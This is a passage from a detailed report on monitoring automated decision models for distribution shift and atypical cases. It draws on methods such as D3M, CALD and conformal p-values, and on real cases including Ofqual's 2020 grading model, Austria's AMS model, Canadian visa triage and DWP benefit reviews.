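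The same comparison gives a minimum for the share of new claims that are novel. If a detector flags 5% of past claims and 9% of new ones, at least 4.2% of the new claims (1 − 0.91/0.95) must be novel, before allowing for sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful maximum exists without further assumptions when records can take infinitely many values, because novel cases may be almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. A council can therefore show that some of its new claims are novel, but it cannot conclude that none are just because the flag rate hasn't risen.

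### Harmless and harmful changes

With enough cases, a test will detect changes that are too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, although the two were supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. This difference was highly statistically significant but did not harm the classifier.

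They suggest judging harm by finding the correct outcomes for the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently labels as new, then comparing the decision model's decisions with those outcomes. In their tests, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. For the council's 10,000 claims, that would be 10 to 100 reviews, costing £300 to £3,000 at £30 each. These claims differ most from past ones, so the model's error rate on them will probably overstate the harm to the whole caseload.

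The size of a change can be only weakly related to the harm it causes, as a hospital model from the COVID-19 pandemic shows. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether Southampton General Hospital, a public hospital in England, would admit an emergency patient. They trained it on 40,309 attendances from before the pandemic and tested it afterwards on stored records, so it did not affect anyone's care.

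In spring 2020 the caseload changed abruptly. Fewer people walked in, fewer had wounds, and the average patient was older and more likely to need admission. The model's AUROC for predicting admission fell only from 85.6% to 82.6%, with no measurable fall in the first weeks of the change. A test of the records could have detected this change before the model got worse. The hospital would then have had to decide whether a possible loss of three points justified replacing the model.

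Another measure, average precision, would have been falsely reassuring. It reflects how many of the model's predicted admissions are correct, and it rose during the pandemic because more patients needed admission, which makes any prediction of admission more likely to be right. But the model made errors more often among patients whom the hospital sent home.

Duckworth and colleagues propose tracking how much each field contributes to the predictions from week to week. The breathing rate's contribution rose in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and again in March 2020. Such tracking helps identify changes that affect the model's output, but it could not formally establish whether the link between records and admissions had changed too.

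### Disagreement as a sign of harm

Reviewing claims takes time, so some researchers look for signs of harm that don't require new outcomes, such as disagreement between models that all fit the past claims well. If these models disagree far more often on this month's claims than on earlier ones, the past data determine the right decisions less well for the new claims.

D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, uses this idea. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

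1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible logits for each case instead of a single set. The average prediction over this range makes the actual decisions.
2. Take a batch of ordinary cases that the network has not seen. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the range, find the share of cases on which each set differs from the actual decisions, and record the largest share. Repeat this with many batches.
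3. Do the same with each new batch, and raise an alarm if its largest share of disagreements exceeds a chosen percentile of the recorded ones.

Suppose each batch contains 50 claims, and in 95% of the ordinary batches the largest disagreement is at most eight claims. If one set of alternative predictions differs from the actual decisions on 11 claims in a new batch, the monitor raises an alarm. If new batches come from the same distribution as the ordinary ones, about 5% will produce a false alarm. After the second stage, the council no longer needs the past claims to run the monitor, which helps if it has to delete personal data.

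The researchers also prove that an idealised version of D3M will detect harmful changes and ignore harmless ones, given enough cases and certain assumptions, including that the correct outcome for each record stays the same. The idealised version searches all models that fit the past cases, while D3M only samples some of them.

D3M was tested on three changes known to reduce a model's accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 50 cases and a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training for every batch.

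| Change | D3M | Detectron | Old-versus-new classifier | Joint MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% | 27% |
| Newly collected photographs | 74% | 83% | 4% | 5% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 59% | 69% |

The disagreement methods were more consistent across the three changes. But on the heart data, the only table of records here, the simple classifier did best. D3M's result on that table varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

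In another test, D3M monitored a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. The model was trained on data from patients treated before 2018 and stayed about as accurate in later years. D3M raised few alarms. The researchers then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included other age groups. Its accuracy fell, and D3M and every other method they tried detected this.

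### CALD and its guarantee

D3M needs a network with a special last layer, so a council can't simply attach it to a tabular foundation model, which comes already trained. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which briefly retrains the decoder, the part of the model that turns internal features into predictions.

The council would set aside some ordinary past claims with known outcomes, called the anchor. When a new batch arrives, CALD stores the model's predictions for it and then adjusts the decoder in 50 small steps to reduce

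L = L_anchor + L_batch

The first term, the anchor loss, is low when the model predicts the true outcomes of the anchor claims. The second is low when the model's predictions for the new batch differ from its stored ones. If the new claims resemble the anchor claims, changing their predictions makes the anchor predictions worse, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new claims lie elsewhere in the model's feature space, the decoder can change their predictions without much effect on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls. An unusually low anchor loss therefore suggests that the new batch differs from the anchor. CALD resets the decoder before each test.

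To find out what is unusual, the council runs the procedure on K ordinary batches and sets the threshold at the lowest 5% of their anchor losses. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

where α is the chosen rate. With α at 5% and K at 50, the limit is 7%. If the council tested its 10,000 monthly claims in batches of 128, as in the published experiments, it would have 78 batches and could expect up to about five false alarms a month. The guarantee holds only if the developers fix all settings in advance. In the main experiments, the researchers chose one setting using known shifted data, so the guarantee does not cover those results. A fixed setting gave similar detection on average, with false alarms close to the limit.

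Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets, seven of them ordinary tables and seven made of images or text converted into numbers. They called a change harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table below shows their average results over the seven harmful and seven harmless changes.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful changes | Silence on harmless changes |
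|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's ordinary confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Joint MMD test with learned similarity | 94% | 17% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |

On average, CALD was much better than the MMD and distance tests at avoiding alarms over harmless changes, but only modestly better than plain confidence. Results varied widely between tables. On the "adult" table, the model became more accurate after the change, and CALD never raised an alarm, while confidence, MMD and nearest-neighbour distance always did. On a bank marketing table, CALD almost always raised an alarm, although the change counted as harmless because accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off. For the council, a fall of that size would mean 440 more wrong decisions among 10,000 claims, so it might welcome the alarm.

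The theory behind CALD's ability to detect shifts is weaker than its false alarm guarantee. The detection theorem covers only severe shifts, in which the new cases are far from the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and none met it. They then directly measured how much the two training goals conflicted. On nine of the ten datasets, the goals conflicted more on ordinary batches than on shifted ones, as the theory assumes. This supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that it will hold on another dataset. They also show that no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harm from novelty, because harm depends only on the cases the model gets wrong, while the monitor reacts to changes among all cases.

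### Late alarms and small groups

The council can't test a batch of claims until the whole batch has arrived. To have an 80% chance of detecting the £40 rise in average rent, with a false alarm rate of 5%, it needs about 785 claims, which is more than two days' worth. To detect a £20 rise, it would need four times as many. The system will have decided most of these claims before the alarm, so the council should keep a list of them in case it has to reopen some.

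A change in a small group barely affects the average for the whole caseload. If 100 of the month's 10,000 claimants have rents one standard deviation higher than before, the average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations and z is 1. Testing each group separately helps if the group is large enough, but the council receives only about 24 claims a year from boat dwellers, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations among them would have a z of only 0.5 after a year. Even a jump from two claims to six in one month would happen by chance about once in 60 months.

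Batch tests of records or predictions miss concept shift, such as a lower savings limit, just as individual detectors do. The error rate changes, but the council learns this only from reviews and appeals. If officials review 300 random claims in each of two periods and the error rate rises from 4% to 9%, the z-statistic for the difference is about 2.5. Appeals can take months and come only from people who contest their decisions.

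US hospitals faced both kinds of change in 2020. Many used a model made by the company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

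The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Across all 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had reached 15% two weeks after the first case, so a simple chart of the alert rate might have prompted an earlier review.

Such a chart could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They explain that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. But hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more alerts might have been justified. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

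Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that performance varied despite local training, with AUROCs from 82% to 92% across four health systems, and that the model still produced a heavy burden of alerts.

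Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine statistical monitoring with an easy way for staff to report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. Their checklist also covers changes that managers often know about in advance, such as new software, new diagnostic codes and mergers with other providers. A council could keep a calendar of changes to forms, benefit rules and data feeds, and review a sample of claims after each one without waiting for an alarm.

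## How have public bodies set atypical cases aside?

Some public bodies have tried to decide in advance which people their model would fit badly. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then needed another way to award A levels, the qualifications that students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants.

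### How the model used a school's past results

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students in order. Their grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used a model to determine how many students at each school would get each grade. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), gives the formula:

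P = c + r × (q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of a school's students who get a certain grade or better in a subject, and c is the share who did so in the previous three years. The model also used results from GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. It used national patterns linking GCSE results to A-level results to predict this share for the school's past students (p) and its current students (q). The match rate r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE results in the past or current group, whichever proportion is lower. If r is 0, only the school's past results count.

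In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students got a B or better. Predictions based on national patterns would have been 38.3% for those students and 43.7% for the current ones, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying this difference by r, which is 0.89, and adding the result to 42.7% gives a prediction of 47.5%. The school has 35 students in the subject, so the 17 highest-ranked get a B or better. A final national adjustment could then change the grades of students who are close to a grade boundary.

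The model used a student's own GCSE results only as part of the group's results. Suppose nobody at a school has received an A* in a subject for three years, and one of this year's 20 students has outstanding GCSEs. In Ofqual's example of the national pattern, 36.1% of students in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A*. If the other 19 students resemble past students, this student raises the predicted share of A*s by at most 1.8 percentage points (36.1% / 20), which is about a third of one student and rounds to zero. Even if ranked first, the student gets at most an A unless the national adjustment raises the grade.

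Ofqual did remove one unusual group, private candidates, from the calculation. They typically take their exams at a school that has not taught them, so the school's past results are a poor guide to theirs. The model calculated everyone else's grades first and then fitted private candidates in by rank. A private candidate who ranked between two students with a C got a C, and one who ranked between a B and a C got whichever was closer to the teachers' grade.

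### Why small groups kept their teachers' grades

In a group of four, a single strong student changes the share of A*s by 25 percentage points, so past results predict little. Ofqual measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of its current and past numbers:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of students taking the subject at the school this year, and n₂ is the number in the past data. H is low if either number is low. For example, 30 current students and two past ones give an H of 3.75. Students received their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10.

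With eight current students and 24 past ones, H is 12 and the teachers' grades have a weight of 30%. If the teachers gave 50% of the group an A or better and the model predicted 20%, the combined figure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20, or 29%. Ofqual chose a gradual change in weight because a single cut-off would have treated schools just above and just below it very differently.

Students in small groups gained from the small-group rule because their teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual had expected this. It simulated generous grading by moving 30% of students up a grade in the 2019 results. Under the rule, the share of A*s rose by 0.57 percentage points across all subjects, but by 12.6 points in Russian, 10.6 in Polish, 7.8 in Latin and 5.9 in German. Ofqual could have lowered the grades of students in larger groups to keep the national average constant, but decided this would be unfair to them.

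The rule depended on group size, not on whether a student was unusual. An ordinary student in a class of three kept the teacher's grade, but the rule did not protect the outstanding student in the class of 20.

### The search for outlying students

Ofqual also looked for such students directly before it released the A-level results, and published the work in December 2020 as *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. It was more concerned about students who were atypical for their school, especially very able students at schools with weaker records, than about statistical outliers, which are usually defined as results far from the others or from a prediction. For these atypical students, even a one-grade difference between the teachers' judgement and the model's grade might be an error.

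In one search, Ofqual selected students whose average GCSE result was more than two standard deviations above the average for everyone taking the same subject at the same school. It kept only those whom teachers had ranked first or second and whose calculated grade differed from the teachers' grade. One optional filter removed schools whose teachers had graded unusually generously, and a second removed students who shared their teachers' grade with more than one classmate. Another search used the teachers' grades instead of GCSE results, with the same filters.

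The table shows how many of the 738,418 A-level entries remained at each stage. An entry is one student in one subject.

| Stage | Search by GCSE results | Search by teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|
| z above 2 | 15,505 | 4,995 |
| Also in the top two ranks, with a different calculated grade | 2,485 (0.34%) | 2,272 (0.31%) |
| Also passes both optional filters | 352 | 509 |

Only 701 entries appear in both columns of the middle row, although the two searches were supposed to find the same kind of student.

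The GCSE search could not examine 125,577 entries, or 17%, because the students lacked suitable GCSE records. To be included, a student had to be 18 and have at least three GCSE results from two years earlier. This would exclude many older students and recent arrivals from abroad, who are among the most likely to be atypical. The search could also miss atypical students in small groups. If four students each have an average GCSE grade of 5 and a fifth has a 9, the fifth student raises the standard deviation so much that their z is at most 2, and a larger gap would not raise it above 2. Ofqual also tried comparing students with those from the previous three years, which made the groups larger.

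Ofqual could not measure a detection rate because nobody knows what grades the students would have achieved in exams, so it had to rely on indirect evidence. The calculated grade matched the teachers' grade for 64% of the entries with unusually high GCSE results, compared with 59% of all entries. Either the model graded these students well, or unusual GCSE results were a poor way to find its mistakes. The grades matched for only 45% of entries with unusually high teachers' grades. Looking for these entries may have been a better way to find the model's mistakes, but it may also have found teachers who were too generous.

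Individual cases were often just as unclear. In one class of 20, the teachers' grades were on average almost identical to the model's, but the model lowered the top student from an A* to an A. Ofqual considered this a potential disadvantage. In a class of 37, the model lowered the top student from an A* to a C. The teachers' grades in that class averaged more than a grade above the model's, so some reduction seemed right, but the correct grade was uncertain.

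Even a perfect search for atypical cases could not have distinguished students with identical evidence, just as a detector cannot distinguish two identical benefit records. Ofqual acknowledged that the available evidence could not separate a student whose exam result would have been the A* their teachers gave them from one whose result would have been the A the model gave them.

Ofqual decided not to correct outlying students' grades automatically because the thresholds for identifying those students were largely arbitrary. Automatic correction would also have raised some grades that were already right and missed others that were wrong. Ofqual planned to rely on appeals instead, in which schools could present further evidence about a student.

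Students received their calculated grades on 13 August 2020. After a public outcry, Ofqual announced on 17 August that each student would get the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. It never used the appeals process for outliers. The new policy protected any outlying student whose teachers had recognised their ability, but it kept the generous grades that the model was meant to correct.

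### Who lost most from the calculated grades?

The model had lowered far more grades than the outlier searches flagged. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), an official analysis, covers 457,420 entries from 246,110 students aged 18. The calculated grade was below the teachers' grade for 39% of entries and above it for about 2%. About 68% of students had at least one lower grade, and 10.3% lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. These losses are measured against the teachers' grades, which may have been too high.

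The risk of losing three grades varied much more between schools than between groups of students. Among students who took three A levels in groups of more than 15, the school accounted for about 31% of the variation in this risk. Sex, ethnicity, deprivation, earlier results and other personal characteristics together explained about 1%. At a typical school, the predicted risk was 15.7% for a white female student and 14.5% for a white male student. It was a little over one percentage point higher for Asian students.

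Noden and colleagues conclude that the model did not systematically and substantially disadvantage particular groups, but this conclusion depends on comparing students at similar schools. Without that adjustment, 15.6% of students with three A levels from the most deprived fifth of areas lost at least three grades, compared with 11.9% from the least deprived fifth. Students from poorer areas more often attended schools where the model lowered many grades, though it may have treated students within the same school alike.

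Among students whose personal details were missing from the national pupil database, 8.4% lost at least three grades, compared with 10.7% of other students. Many of those with missing details attended independent schools or sixth-form colleges. Small groups cannot fully explain the difference, because it was larger among students whose groups all had more than 15 members (9.5% compared with 13.0%).

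Students in the top fifth by GCSE results had about half the odds of a three-grade loss compared with students in the middle fifth. A high rank probably protected many of them. But this average includes able students at schools with excellent records, so it is weak evidence about an able student at a school where nobody had recently done well. The comparison also leaves out one-grade losses, which might lose such a student a university place.

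### Incomplete work histories in Austria

The Austrian employment service, AMS, commissioned a model to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, described in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018). Its designers used a different estimate where the data had gaps. The model placed people in a high group if they had more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months, and in a low group if they had less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else went into a middle group.

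The main estimates covered people whose social insurance records had no gaps in the four years before they became unemployed. The designers built separate models for young people, migrants and people with fragmented work histories, such as parents returning to work. Without these models, the system might have failed to distinguish people who had been out of work from people whose work was not recorded. For example, someone who recently moved to Austria may have worked abroad for twenty years without appearing in Austrian records.

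A separate model for people with fragmented histories can still produce harsh results. The model for people with complete records put only 4% of them in the low group when they became unemployed. In Vienna, the separate model put 29% of people with fragmented histories in the low group and none in the high group. The low rating was correct for 89% of those who received it. The Vienna figures cover about 8,000 periods of unemployment, so about 250 of the low ratings were wrong. The separate model also grouped together people whose records had gaps for different reasons.

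A complete record could still describe an unusual person. The main model used broad categories, including three age groups, a yes-or-no field for health limitations, and two occupational groups (production and services). Someone with a rare skill that employers badly needed would look like anyone else in the same occupational group. Even so, the categories allowed 81,000 combinations. Holl and colleagues estimated chances at the start of unemployment from about 440,000 cases, all in combinations with at least ten cases. Those cases can fill at most 44,000 combinations, so at least 37,000 had fewer than ten.

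The formula can still calculate a chance for such a combination because it adds a fixed amount for each characteristic. A health limitation, for instance, lowers the score by 0.67 whether the person is 25 or 55. If a limitation hurts an older person's prospects more, the formula will overestimate that person's chance.

In training slides, AMS (2020) described the estimate as a second opinion and left the decision to advisers in most cases. For young people, a fixed rule determined the group.

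### Routine visa applications in Canada

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, looks for typical cases instead of atypical ones. In 2018 it began using data analysis to sort online visitor visa applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

The system uses rules that come partly from officers and partly from data analysis. If an application is routine, the system approves its eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the visa requirements. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* still lists this arrangement, and officials updated the record of its impact assessment on the Open Government Portal in January 2025.

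IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one example of non-complex applications, those from certain people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Other applications go to officers, sorted by complexity. The system cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

Unlike a typical novelty detector, IRCC's system identifies routine applications and sends the rest to an officer, so IRCC does not need to foresee every unusual circumstance. The system can still miss an unusual application that matches a routine profile. Suppose Canada approved a woman's visit eight years ago, and she has since lost her job and home and does not intend to leave after her next visit. If the rules rely on her earlier approval and her form shows nothing unusual, the system may approve her eligibility. The officer who then checks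 her admissibility may have no reason to question her eligibility.

### The same designs in a benefit office

Ofqual's small-group rule counts comparable cases, the Austrian model looks for gaps in a person's history, and the Canadian system checks for a match with a routine profile. The table shows what would happen if the housing-benefit council adopted each design. The three claimants have filled in every field on the form.

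| Design | Boat dweller | Nineteen-year-old with four dependants | Woman with a second rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide if there are few past claims with the same type of tenancy | Reaches an official | Missed | Missed |
| Separate estimates for incomplete records | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Automatic awards for routine claims only | Reaches an official | Reaches an official | Reaches an official |

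With ten past claims and two new ones, the boat dwellers have an H of 3.3, so under Ofqual's rule human judgement would prevail. This works only because the council counts claims by type of tenancy. If it counted them by district, as Ofqual counted students by school and subject, the boat dwellers would be counted in groups of thousands. The nineteen-year-old rents from a private landlord, so she is already in a large group. To protect her, the council would have to count claimants by age and household size together, and know in advance that this combination mattered.

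Separate estimates don't help any of the three because their forms are complete. Such estimates would help a claimant who recently arrived from abroad and cannot provide an income history, but they would be only as good as the past claims from people with similar gaps.

The Canadian design does best in the table, partly because it never refuses anyone automatically. The woman's record looks like an ordinary refusal, so an official must examine it but will learn of her second rent only by asking. The design is weaker when the missing fact counts against the claimant. If a man has not reported that his partner has moved in, his claim may look routine and receive an automatic award.

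The protection also depends on how narrowly the council defines "routine". If 60% of its 10,000 monthly claims matched the profile, officials would have to decide the other 4,000, most of which would probably be ordinary.

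## How many cases should be flagged, and does human review correct them?

Few councils could spare the staff to decide 4,000 claims a month by hand. A council with a novelty detector can instead set the detector's threshold to flag only as many claims as its officials have time to review. But the council can't tell from a raw score, such as a distance of 1.8, how many ordinary claims score higher.

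### A threshold from past scores

Conformal p-values convert any novelty score into a false alarm rate. The council sets aside some ordinary past claims, which its developers must not use to build the detector, and scores them. These are the reference cases. For each new claim, the council calculates

p = (1 + number of reference cases scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference cases. Suppose there are 999, and 29 of them score at least as high as the new claim. Then p is 30/1,000, or 3%. If the council flags every claim with a p of 5% or less, it flags those that at most 49 reference cases equal or exceed.

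If a new claim comes from the same process as the reference cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking by score, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50 and causing a false alarm. This holds for any detector, good or bad. Ties between scores can only make a false alarm less likely.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every claim a random score would also meet it, with a detection rate of 5%.

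The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of reference cases the council might have drawn, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasises. The council has only one set. With 999 reference cases, its actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution and could plausibly be from 3.7% to 6.4%, or about 370 to 640 false alarms among 9,900 ordinary claims a month. With 9,999 reference cases, the range narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%.

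Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference cases, their adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%. The council would then flag fewer claims and miss more of the novel ones.

Developers can break the guarantee by reusing training cases as reference cases. A nearest-neighbour detector would match each reused case to itself at a distance of zero, so the reference scores would be too low and ordinary new claims would look unusual beside them. Unrecognised novel claims among the reference cases have the opposite effect. If 20 of the 999 are novel and have very high scores, they account for 20 of the 49 scores above the threshold. This lowers the false alarm rate to about 3%, but it also lowers the detection rate.

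The guarantee also fails when ordinary claims change, for example because rents rise. The council can replace old reference cases with recent ones, but officials should check the new ones. Otherwise, the system will gradually come to treat a new kind of claim as ordinary.

The council may want to combine the month's p-values to test whether the month contains any novel claims. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same reference cases. If those cases happen to have low scores, every new p-value will be too low. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new claims as reference cases, the method's false alarm rate is about 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They provide a correction.

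### Most flagged claims are ordinary

Suppose again that 100 of the month's 10,000 claims are novel. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, only 14% of the flagged claims are novel. If each novel claim is unusual in only one of its hundred fields, the detection rate falls to 16%. The table compares the two situations, assuming each review costs £30.

| | 80% detection | 16% detection |
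|---|---|---|
| Novel claims flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Ordinary claims flagged | 495 | 495 |
| All flagged claims | 575 | 511 |
| Share that are novel | 14% | 3% |
| Reviews for each novel claim found | 7 | 32 |
| Cost for each novel claim found | £216 | £958 |

The workload falls by only 11%, so a manager who counts referrals will hardly notice that the detector now misses most novel claims. Checking a few unflagged claims would not reveal it either. Novel claims make up 0.2% of unflagged claims in the first situation and 0.9% in the second, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain at most one. Planting 50 test claims that resemble the novel ones would reveal the problem faster, because the detector would flag about 40 of them in the first situation and eight in the second.

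If a review takes an hour and an official has 140 hours a month for reviews, the council needs about four officials in either situation. Thorough reviews can take far longer. In DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025 and reports 923,630 reviews in the year to that month. That is about 156 reviews a year for each post, or three a week, though the actual pace was probably higher because DWP was still expanding the programme. At three a week, the council would need about 44 officials for 575 referrals.

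DWP's reviewers find errors more often than the council's officials would. Of the 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, 21% found a claim that was underpaid or overpaid. The programme targets claims at risk of being incorrect, so its base rate is much higher than the council's 1%. The share of reviews that found an incorrect payment fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the number of reviews grew.

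The council could limit the share of ordinary claims among those it flags instead of the false alarm rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the month's m p-values from lowest to highest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ α × k/m

The procedure then flags the k claims with the lowest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged claims will be ordinary. Bates and colleagues prove that this holds for conformal p-values even though they are all computed from the same reference cases.

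The procedure suits large groups of novel claims better than isolated ones. Suppose the council accepts that half the flagged claims may be ordinary, so α is 50%. With 999 reference cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.1%, and the condition holds only if k is at least 20. The procedure therefore flags either no claims or at least 20. A single extraordinary claim in an otherwise normal month would go unflagged, although a fixed 5% threshold would catch it. With 9,999 reference cases, the minimum number of flagged claims falls to two.

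### Small groups get more flags

A detector tends to flag members of small groups more often than other people, so the overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 ordinary claims come from people who recently arrived from abroad. The detector flags 80 of them (40%) and 415 of the other 9,700 (4.3%). The overall false alarm rate is 5%, as the council intended, but recent arrivals account for 16% of false alarms and only 2% of ordinary claims.

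The consequences of a flag depend on what the council does next. An official might notice that the claimant has misread a question and correct the form. But if the review takes three weeks and the council pays nothing in the meantime, the claimant could fall into arrears. The flag could also lead officials to treat the claimant as a suspect.

The council could equalise false alarm rates by comparing each claim only with reference cases from the same group, but a group needs at least 19 reference cases before a new claim can have a p as low as 5%. Even if all ten past boat dwellers served as reference cases, the lowest possible p for a new one would be 1/11, or 9%. The council would then never flag boat dwellers, so the people for whom the model is least reliable would lose their review. It would be better to accept a higher flag rate where the model makes more mistakes, set a deadline for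 reviews and make provisional payments.

Referring low-confidence claims can harm a small group in another way, by leaving too many wrong decisions about its members in place. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain generally improved average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. The invented figures below show how.

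| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Model correct | 900 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Referred claims on which the model was correct | 70 | 22 |
| Referred claims on which the model was wrong | 80 | 8 |
| Model correct on the remaining claims | 830 of 850 (98%) | 38 of 70 (54%) |

Across both groups, accuracy on the claims the model decides rises from 87% to 94%. A council that looked only at this figure would miss that, in the small group, the referrals remove more correct decisions than wrong ones because the model is often confident and wrong.

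Referring cases to human review can widen the gap in accuracy between groups if the model has learned a pattern that holds for most people but not for a small group. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for dealing with distribution shift, reports that Jones and colleagues observed this effect in settings with such spurious correlations. The gap before any referral was a strong indicator of how large it would become.

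Jones and colleagues therefore recommend making the model about equally accurate for all groups before letting it abstain. They did this with group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model to reduce the error of the worst-performing group rather than the average error. Abstention could then work well. The method requires someone to identify the groups beforehand, and nobody is likely to have listed teenagers with several dependants. The model might also memorise the outcomes of a group as small as ten. Jones and colleagues leave open how to account for the downsides of abstaining and for different referral rates between groups.

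### Unusual or suspicious?

A bank can use a novelty score to find transactions that may be fraudulent, and a hospital can use one to find patients who need another test. Bates and colleagues mention fraud and medical diagnosis as applications of outlier detection. A benefit office could use the same score to look for fraud or to find claims that need further assessment. One official might open the boat dweller's claim to check whether the boat exists, and another to check whether the rules allow for mooring fees.

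An unusual record is usually weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the detector flags 10% of these and 5% of honest claims. It flags 20 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so 96% of the flagged claims are honest. Fraudsters also have good reason to make their claims look normal. DWP notes that fraudulent requests for advances may share characteristics with legitimate ones because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. If they do this well, their claims will be less unusual than honest ones.

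DWP's trial of machine learning for Targeted Case Reviews, which became public in November 2026, covers claims that may be incorrect. According to IBTimes UK, DWP has not published how the model works and says some of its criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system. The model may not be a novelty detector. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said it would help officials prioritise cases and that the department would consider alternatives if it did not perform as expected. Staff will make every decision on the selected cases.

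The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects to what happens before that decision. It argues that large-scale reviews may cause needless stress to people whose claims are correct, and says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. A claimant who doesn't know why the model selected them can't point out that their circumstances are merely uncommon.

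Whether a review counts as suspicion depends partly on wording. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The minister gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is compatible with the trial, which selects claims for review. But the same answer lists Targeted Case Reviews among the department's activities against fraud. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) likewise call them a fraud and error reduction programme, which millions of claimants will go through in the coming years. Their study, based partly on interviews with 22 claimants, is the first empirical research on the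 reviews.

DWP's older model for advances shows how hard it is to check which groups bear the burden of selection. For each group, the department compares how often the model flags people with how often staff then reject their requests. It treats a high flag rate as a good sign if the rejection rate is also high, as it was for people who reported an illness. Non-UK nationals had a higher flag rate than UK nationals but an equivalent rejection rate. Some age groups had a higher flag rate and a lower rejection rate than people aged 35 to 44. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups and said it would retrain the model.

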